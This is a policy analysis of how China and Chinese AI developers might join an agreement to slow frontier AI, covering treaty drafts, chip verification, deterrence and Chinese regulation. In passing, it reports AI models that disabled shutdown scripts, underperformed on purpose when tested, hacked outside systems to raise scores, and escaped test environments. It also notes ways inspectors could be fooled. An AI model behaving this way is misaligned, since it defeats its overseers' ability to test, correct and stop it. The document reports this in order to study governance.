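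Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know whether the delay happened, since the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the filing for its share sale, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the company's internal schedule with its training records, if the company let the evaluator publish the result.

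Amodei still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He hopes instead for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because recruits and customers demand them from other companies. thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set such an example without leading, while racing to lead encourages everyone else to race. Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. The method would probably have little effect on DeepSeek either way, since few researchers choose between job offers from DeepSeek in Hangzhou and from companies in San Francisco.

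### Clubs that outsiders can join

Other designs use market access to bring outsiders in. They are modeled on the climate club that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 as a remedy for free-riding. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out cost more than joining, not to match the carbon in each product. Nordhaus calculated that voluntary agreements without penalties achieve very little, but that fairly small tariffs could sustain a large club. He also found that higher carbon prices made membership harder to sustain, because joining cost more.

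The earlier five-developer example shows how this would work. Slowing down cost a developer 2.5 and brought it a benefit of 1, so each was 1.5 better off outside, whatever the others did. Suppose three developers form a pact that shuts outsiders out of a market worth 2 to each outsider. An outsider now gets 3 from the members' slowdowns but loses 2 from the exclusion, which leaves it with 1. As a fourth member it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it joins. A developer that takes the danger less seriously, and values each slowdown at only 0.4, would join only if the penalty for staying out were more than 2.1.

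If the penalty remains after a developer joins, it no longer has this effect. The outsider still gets 1, but by joining it would get 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5. It is 1.5 better off outside, just as it was with no penalty. The penalty makes a rival poorer, which may suit the members for other reasons, but it gives the rival no reason to slow down. Export controls that stay in place regardless of China's behaviour work like this penalty.

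In 2023, Robert Trager and co-authors applied the club idea to AI by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for enforcing agreed standards on civilian AI. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could stop exporting specialised chips to them. In civil aviation, international auditors similarly examine how well a government oversees its airlines and leave regulation of the airlines to that government.

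Certification would have an advantage for China over Amodei's second step. Amodei chooses members by their political system, so China could negotiate with his coalition but never join it. Trager and his co-authors would choose members by how they regulate AI, a standard Chinese regulators could in principle meet without changing how China is governed. Foreign inspectors would also have less need to enter DeepSeek's offices, although other countries would then depend on Beijing to supervise its own companies honestly. The certification proposal does not cover military AI, where the rivalry is strongest.

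Hassabis would start with industry. He connected Amodei's essay to Google DeepMind's call for a standards body covering the whole frontier AI industry. At Davos in January, he had called cooperation on safety standards between countries such as the United States and China "vitally needed". A standards body can't force anyone to comply, but it would gain influence if governments and large customers refused to buy models it had not approved. Chinese developers need foreign customers, so some might then submit their models for testing. The body would have little influence over users who download open weights for free.

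Market access is therefore better suited to enforcing modest obligations, such as testing models before a sale, than a slowdown. Nordhaus's result supports this, since a more demanding club needs stronger penalties.

### Containment and cooperation

The main objection to a coalition like Amodei's is that it asks China to help manage a shared danger while trying to hold China back. Chinese critics quickly pointed this out, and some Western critics agree. Shultz thinks Amodei is inflaming relations with the country that the United States most needs to work with on AI safety, and complains that he implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. Amodei's June essay proposes an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies, and The Decoder described this as Cold War logic.

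The Toda Peace Institute makes the more practical criticism that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. It adds that a coalition without large parts of the world would struggle to verify compliance and to gain legitimacy. The point about verification is hard to answer, because a coalition can put evaluators inside Anthropic but not inside Moonshot without China's consent.

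Anthropic's reply, which it made in May, is that productive talks are most likely when the United States has a large advantage in capability, and that it needs a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. This argument rests on a reasonable suspicion that China would see no need to negotiate if it were about to overtake the United States. A close race could also make both governments too nervous to restrain their companies.

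But a lead gives the United States bargaining power only if it can offer something that China wants. Access to restricted American chips might be one such thing. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying them to China would have a "huge, really huge" impact. Anthropic uses the remark as evidence that the controls are working, but it also suggests that Chinese companies might concede a lot to have them relaxed. Amodei's plan would not test this, because it commits to keeping the controls in place.

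If the coalition sells China chips in exchange for restraint, China could keep the chips and abandon the restraint. Renting out computing power in data centres abroad would be easier to reverse, since the owner could cut off a developer that broke the terms. Amodei has asked Washington to crack down on this kind of remote access. His fear is understandable when access comes without conditions, but conditional access might be one of the safer things the coalition can offer.

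The coalition would also have to bargain early. With a lead of six and a half months, American developers who worked at half speed for half a year would end up only three and a half months ahead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. The Americans could threaten to speed up again, but each month of slowing down alone would reduce the advantage that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate. A bigger lead at the start would give them more time to negotiate, but it might convince Beijing that the talks were meant to keep it behind.

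## How would an agreement built around the United States and China work?

In an agreement built around the United States and China, each government would be responsible for every AI developer on its territory. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to obey its limits without signing anything, because Chinese law would impose them. The most detailed draft of such an agreement would ban frontier training and put nearly all AI chips under inspection. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres today, but they don't yet have a reliable way to check what the chips inside are computing. The draft also depends on China wanting to join, since no country could safely use the draft's harshest penalties against a nuclear power.

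Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, because they believe nobody knows how to build it safely. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much less. A version of the MIRI paper presented at a conference in 2026 offers the draft as an example of how the prohibition proposed in October 2025 could work in practice. Peng Zhang of Z.ai signed that proposal, so at least one Chinese chief executive has endorsed the draft's aim. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

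### How much training the draft would allow

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead propose limiting the computation used in training, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would ban training runs.
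- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need permission, and inspectors could monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without asking anyone.

DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, and the agreement would prohibit it from training another model that size. People could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones, but developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train one of them further.

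For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, so either could block it.

A limit on computation weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely enough to require monitoring under the draft agreement. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such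 as drug discovery, could continue.

The authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restrictions would also be hard to enforce. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention.

### Who would control the chips

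Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. The H100 is a common chip for training AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. Governments would list the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days and get approval before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

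The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would govern the agreement by consensus. Either country could veto the decisions of a technical body that would run the inspections and adjust the thresholds. China would therefore help write the rules. *China Daily* complained that the American proposals did not allow this. Other countries could make the same complaint about this draft, because the council could amend the agreement without them.

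The draft also offers China access to AI chips, which Amodei's coalition does not. Members could normally buy them from one another, as long as inspectors could track them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep refusing to sell China the most advanced ones. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but its companies could keep running the better models they already had.

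### How the limits would reach a Chinese company

Under the draft, a government promises not to exceed the training limits or let any company in its jurisdiction exceed them. China would have to pass laws to that effect, set up or choose an agency to enforce them, and punish violations severely enough to deter others. DeepSeek would then have to declare its chips to that agency, report any medium-sized training run in advance, and let the inspectors in. Refusing would break Chinese law, and China would violate the agreement if it let DeepSeek refuse.

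American companies would come under the limits in the same way. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to them, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

A company could try to avoid the agreement's limits by dividing its work between countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to run chips in a third. Each member government would have to stop the part that happened on its own territory. Moonshot could not avoid the limits by renting a data centre in another member country, but it might by renting one in a country that had not joined.

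### What would happen to countries that stayed out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join. Members would get chips, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and some security benefits. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Companies in non-member countries could still rent monitored chips abroad, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too.

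Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate its membership. The proposed agreement would copy the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would commit to the agreement's principles and accept inspections without signing it.

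If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members would usually start with sanctions and visa bans. Under the draft, they could as a last resort sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country that never joined would not have agreed to this and might well retaliate.

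A member that left would still face these measures. It would have to give a year's notice and during that year surrender or destroy its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The authors point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions, so a determined government might ignore these terms as well. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

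These measures might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. They are much less credible against China, which makes its own chips and has nuclear weapons. The United States decided against attacking China's nuclear sites even before China had a bomb. The draft could help the two powers control everyone else, but it depends on China's consent and has no way to secure it.

### Finding the chips

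Verification begins with finding the chips. Scher and colleagues propose comparing companies' declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Satellites would detect the power lines and waste heat, but inspectors might still have to visit a site such as an aluminium smelter to confirm that it wasn't a data centre.

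The table uses the paper's figures to compare how fast a hidden cluster could reach the banned level with how easily others could find it.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration | Can others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | With difficulty |
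| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | With great difficulty |

The middle row is the most worrying because a thousand chips could exceed the limit in less than two weeks, and other governments might never find them. But the limit is well below the frontier, and a training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years. Hidden clusters of this size are therefore a greater threat to a strict ban than to an agreement that limits only the largest models.

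Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip less than about 300 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think governments could introduce it in about a year. It reveals almost nothing except location. However, it works only once the chip is connected, and they designed it to check exported chips, not to find chips that a country might be hiding. Scher and colleagues warn that owners could refuse the software updates that tracking requires and that a state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

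### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for banned training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In one, a developer declares a training run and keeps a record of its code, data and results. A separate, secure computer then repeats part of the run to check that the results match. Power meters estimate how much computation the whole data centre performed, and a large gap between that estimate and the total for the declared jobs would suggest a secret run.

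This could catch both a false declaration and an undeclared run at a known site. But the secure computer would handle the developer's model, data and code, which a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides guard it and that it release only the result of the check. Nobody has yet built such a system and shown that it withstands a state trying to cheat. Researchers still need to learn, for example, how to spot data designed to fool the check and how to estimate the power a given job should use. Devices that intercept traffic between chips also need more work, as do security features inside the chips. In both cases, the two sides would have to trust whoever made the hardware.

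A cruder method, in which inspectors replace the cables between chips with slow ones, could work sooner. With the training methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so chips with slow cables could still answer users' questions but could not train a large model. Inspectors would learn little about the developer's work. The method would be less effective if training needed less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts research on such training methods.

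Scher and colleagues thought that good monitoring features inside chips were probably two to five years away. Until then, their draft agreement relies on inspectors at the sites, and if the inspectors can't tell what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. Inspectors would report what they learned about declared runs to both governments, so American officials would see a good deal of DeepSeek's work and Chinese officials would see a good deal of OpenAI's. Inspections could start sooner than monitoring through the chips, but they would expose more secrets.

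### Surprise inspections, spies and whistleblowers

A member that suspected a secret data centre could ask for a surprise inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search vehicles as they left. Governments already know how to carry out an inspection, which can show whether a building contains chips but may also show a rival how a sensitive site works.

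Inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run.

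The draft's larger weakness is that the council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own soil. Baker and colleagues note that others could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear matters. That would justify ending the agreement, but inspectors still wouldn't know what was in the building.

Each power would also keep spying on the other, which the draft explicitly allows. Spies might learn of a project that no satellite could see. But a government that showed its evidence to others might reveal how it was collected, and they might not believe the government without seeing the evidence.

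Whistleblowers could report almost any violation, including banned research that uses few chips. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented them from reporting, protect their families and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer on a secret Chinese project would need to trust a foreign promise of protection before reporting it. Still, a large project needs hundreds of people, including builders and technicians, and any one of them could report it.

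### How limits on computation could fail

Smuggled chips are missing from the sales records that inspectors would use to check declarations. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even if inspectors found 99% of them, 1,000 to 10,000 would remain hidden. Someone who gathered the hidden chips in one place could complete a banned training run in 12 days with 1,000 of them, or in 28 hours with 10,000.

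Members can't withhold chips that China makes itself, and foreign sales records don't include them, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using cameras, stock checks and interviews with employees to find unauthorised production. They also doubt that members could make shared export controls work against a country that later broke the agreement. Such a country could keep the chips it had bought and, if it had its own factories, go on making more.

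More efficient training would make both problems worse. If the computation needed kept falling to a third each year, after four years a group of 16 chips, too small to require registration, could finish in nine days a training run that would have taken it two years at the start. The estimated rate of decline comes from a 2024 study, and progress may be faster now that AI systems do more of the research.

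The draft also needs updating because AI has since begun to speed up AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, it wasn't clear to them that running existing models would do much to advance superintelligence, so they focused on stopping new training. An agreement made now would also have to control how people use existing models, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

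### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers can restrain one another without a treaty. In the paper's account, a great power would sabotage any rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Because each side knows this, neither should expect to finish such a project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

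"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of escalating responses. A government would first spy on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with its training data or chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes come near the top, though the paper says they would probably be unnecessary. It also recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them.

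Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would be ineffective, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify compliance. Deterrence doesn't require DeepSeek or China to sign anything. The United States would only have to judge that a Chinese project was dangerous and be able to stop it, and China could do the same to an American project.

The critics' most basic question is what would trigger an attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. The obvious candidate is the moment when AI systems begin to do AI research entirely by themselves. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers will approach this point gradually, and that a rival may have too little time to react once they reach it. It also finds the proposal circular, because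 governments are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research is a usable red line and would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that threats can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice a blackout, while a foreign government might not notice that a company had handed its research over to AI.

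Critics also worry about war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left. Leaving projects easy to sabotage avoids that danger but creates another, because a rival that can enter a data centre to damage a model may also be able to steal the model. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient.

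Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. Agreed steps on the escalation ladder would at least give a government the chance to back down before anyone launched missiles. This reply is fair if states would attack anyway, but less convincing if they would otherwise hesitate, because a plan that makes sabotage seem normal could lead them to attack.

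Even a successful attack might achieve little. MIRI notes that developers save copies of a model during training and could restart from an earlier one. It also notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A government could also hide a project, move it underground or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and that a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence is useful even if it only slows a project or pushes it towards safer methods.

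In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that all this would work in the case where China tries to stop an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The inputs are personal guesses, but raising each to 80% would still give only about 51%.

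MIRI would set the red line earlier, at something easier to detect, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. That would make deterrence similar to the draft agreement, which also counts chips and allows attacks as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements, because rivals who fear sabotage have a reason to let inspectors in. Deterrence would threaten Chinese developers regardless of what they or their government had signed, but American developers are ahead, so they would probably be the first targets.

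## Can Chinese law, company practice or government talks stand in for a signature?

So far, none of the three can replace a promise to slow down. Chinese law binds developers more firmly than any voluntary commitment, but it mostly regulates what AI services tell the public, and a company can train and internally use a model without registering it. Some Chinese developers have made their models safer without developing them more slowly. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but both have rejected the slowdown that American companies asked for.

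### Registration and testing

China has no general AI law, although The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) mentions research into one. The main binding rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

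The company first tests the model itself, then sends the regulator's provincial office the results, information about its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials then ask the model their own questions. If they and the regulator's head office approve, the service goes on a public register and can launch.

In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document on what companies have to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at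 least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

A 90% pass rate may be good enough for awkward political questions, but it would be far too low for questions about biological weapons, where a single useful answer could do the damage. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that Chinese experts were increasingly concerned about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, but that the Communist Party kept an "unwavering focus" on information content.

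Registration gives China officials who examine a model before release and can refuse it, which a pacing agreement would need. China wouldn't have to set up a new agency to add a test of whether a model can do AI research by itself. But the Interim Measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Moonshot could train a model ten times larger than its last one, run thousands of copies as researchers and never register it. That is close to what the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* fear most. The Interim Measures require developers to use lawful training data, but they don't limit how much computation a developer uses or how capable a model becomes.

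### New rules for agents

Since 2026, Chinese regulators have paid more attention to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stopping it and recovering from the damage. Users should keep the final say over what the agent does.

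China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's had done in July.

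A mandatory standard would be stronger than the Seoul commitments in one way, because Chinese companies couldn't opt out, including those like Moonshot that have signed nothing. But a rule about how agents behave doesn't limit how fast they improve. A developer that built good emergency stops could comply and still release a much more capable agent every month.

### The framework of September 2026

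TC260 published its third AI safety framework in Chinese and English on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay. The internet regulator guided the work and companies helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already tends to accelerate its own progress as models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can predict and control. The drafters evidently know of the incidents that alarmed American researchers, since the framework describes reported cases in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to raise their scores.

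Under the framework's principles, however, China should give equal weight to development and safety while treating the promotion of AI innovation as its first priority. The principles also recommend that regulators use "sandboxes", controlled trials in which companies may make mistakes without the usual consequences. They do call for work on shared rules for catastrophic risks, but they set no ceiling on capability or training.

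One principle in the framework closely follows a July speech by President Xi, who called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in the translation MIRI published. The framework repeats this list in the same order and, like Xi, adds that AI must remain under human control. Its warnings about loss of control therefore have support at the top of the government, as does its lack of any mention of slowing AI development.

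The framework is "not mandatory", but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Korean news site OhmyNews reports that the framework's ideas could gain force by shaping national standards, which in turn shape rules for particular industries that companies then apply to their own products. A Chinese developer that ignored the framework would be taking a bigger risk than an American company that ignored a voluntary pledge.

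A researcher quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) described checking compliance through a combination of companies' own assessments, third-party reviews and spot checks by regulators. On paper this goes further than the White House accord, which doesn't provide for government checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a centre under the internet regulator, told the same broadcaster that China still urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and weak safeguards. The Standard notes that China, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

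The table shows how far each of these rules would go towards pacing.

| Rule | Does it bind developers? | What does it apply to? | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Yes | Services for the public in mainland China | Only the data |
| Agent policy (May 2026) | It sets requirements for them | Agents and how they behave | No |
| Agent safety standard (in draft) | Yes, once in force | Agents | Unlikely, given its subject |
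| TC260 framework (September 2026) | No, though regulators may use it | AI from development to retirement | Its principles set no ceiling |

The framework grades the risk of AI systems by where people use them, how widely they use them and how intelligent the systems are. This grading might become more useful for pacing if a regulator turned the intelligence criterion into a capability threshold that triggered stricter rules. The framework itself uses the grades to match safeguards to risks, so even the highest grade need not stop a project.

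The Chinese framework also treats American policy as a danger. Its list of risks inherent in AI includes countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. An American negotiator who proposed the framework as a shared starting point would first have to deal with that passage.

### What the companies do without signing

Moonshot is the best example of voluntary restraint by a Chinese developer. It signed neither the Seoul nor the Alliance commitments, but it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

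Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth, for the sake of safety, though no foreign agreement required it to. The new model still scored 48 points higher than the old one, so anyone who downloaded it got a model that was much better at hacking. People with enough skill and computing power could also train the missing material back in.

The previous Kimi model, K3, showed why a developer might worry. In August it got around the restrictions of a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes what seems to be the same episode and credits the finding to the American company Frontier Security. She also points to a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". The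 people running Chinese developers have very likely noticed the problem.

Several Chinese developers are working towards AI that the American signers want to be able to slow down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Neither the Seoul commitments nor its chief executive's signature on the call to prohibit superintelligence has stopped Z.ai from pursuing self-improvement, so we may be able to infer less from DeepSeek's missing signature than it seems.

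One explanation is that these companies expect AI to match people at most work but not to far surpass them. That is jacquesthibs's impression of Chinese developers, and if it is right, they would see self-improvement as an ordinary way to make research cheaper. Foreigners may also be missing some of the work. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian, who argues that many in the West underestimate how far along China is, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for self-improvement.

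### A Chinese rule for when to stop

The Chinese document closest to a stopping rule is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Neither organization is one of the seven companies. The framework covers misuse for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

The framework sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line and a red line. If a model crosses the yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. A company that adopted this rule would be promising roughly what the Seoul signatories promised, with thresholds that the framework has already partly defined.

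The laboratory also tested models from several countries against these thresholds in 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Models have improved so much since then that these results offer little reassurance about models in late 2026. But the testing does show that a Chinese institute can run the tests a pacing agreement would need, including one for automated research.

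But adoption is voluntary, and the laboratory has no authority over DeepSeek or Alibaba. The thresholds would also stop a model only once it was dangerous, which is later than the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* want.

### How Chinese developers compare with American ones

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 compares safety practice at American and Chinese developers more broadly. The institute used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and information sharing. Eight outside experts then graded each company.

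Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek all got a D, and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. The Chinese companies did badly, but so did two of the five American ones. The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta was much larger than the gap between Meta and DeepSeek. On plans for controlling AI that surpasses people, no company got higher than a D.

Companies score better under this method if they publish. Anthropic gets credit for a safety framework that anyone can read, while a Chinese company that gives its test results to a regulator may get none. The institute cautioned in an earlier edition that sharing information and making one's own safety rules are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese developers rely on them less because the government already regulates AI. The low grades are therefore better evidence that outsiders can't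 tell what Chinese developers do than that the developers do nothing. The grades also predate the Kimi K3 models and the 2026 rules for agents.

Not knowing what DeepSeek is training is by itself a serious problem for an agreement on pacing, because American developers would have to decide whether to slow down without that information. Even excellent safety work at DeepSeek would not help them if it were unpublished.

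### China's safety institute network

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, is China's counterpart to the British and American government institutes that test frontier models. But it is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions, and it imposes no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found few signs that it would test models itself.

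Some of its members, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, do test models. They look for ordinary problems, such as answers that harm China's image, and for severe ones, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found it hard to judge the quality of some of this work.

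The network's members include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and its leaders credibly say that the government supports them. They could explain a pacing proposal to Chinese officials much better than Anthropic could. But the network's exact relationship to the government is unclear, so a promise from it could not be treated as a promise from China. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed it largely to get a seat in international discussions.

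### Summits and a new organisation

China's record at the international AI summits is mixed. It signed at Bletchley but not at Seoul. It signed the final statement at Paris in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration a year later. None of these texts limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so China's signature on one of them is weak evidence of whether it would accept such a limit.

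The summits may have mattered more inside China. Singer and colleagues think that inviting Chinese scientists and officials to Bletchley helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject there, though a less important one than economic growth.

Beijing now has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July. The September framework calls it an authoritative and open platform for international work on AI safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that the organisation would replace the safety institute network as China's main voice abroad. But the United States hasn't joined, so no rules its members adopt could slow down OpenAI or Anthropic.

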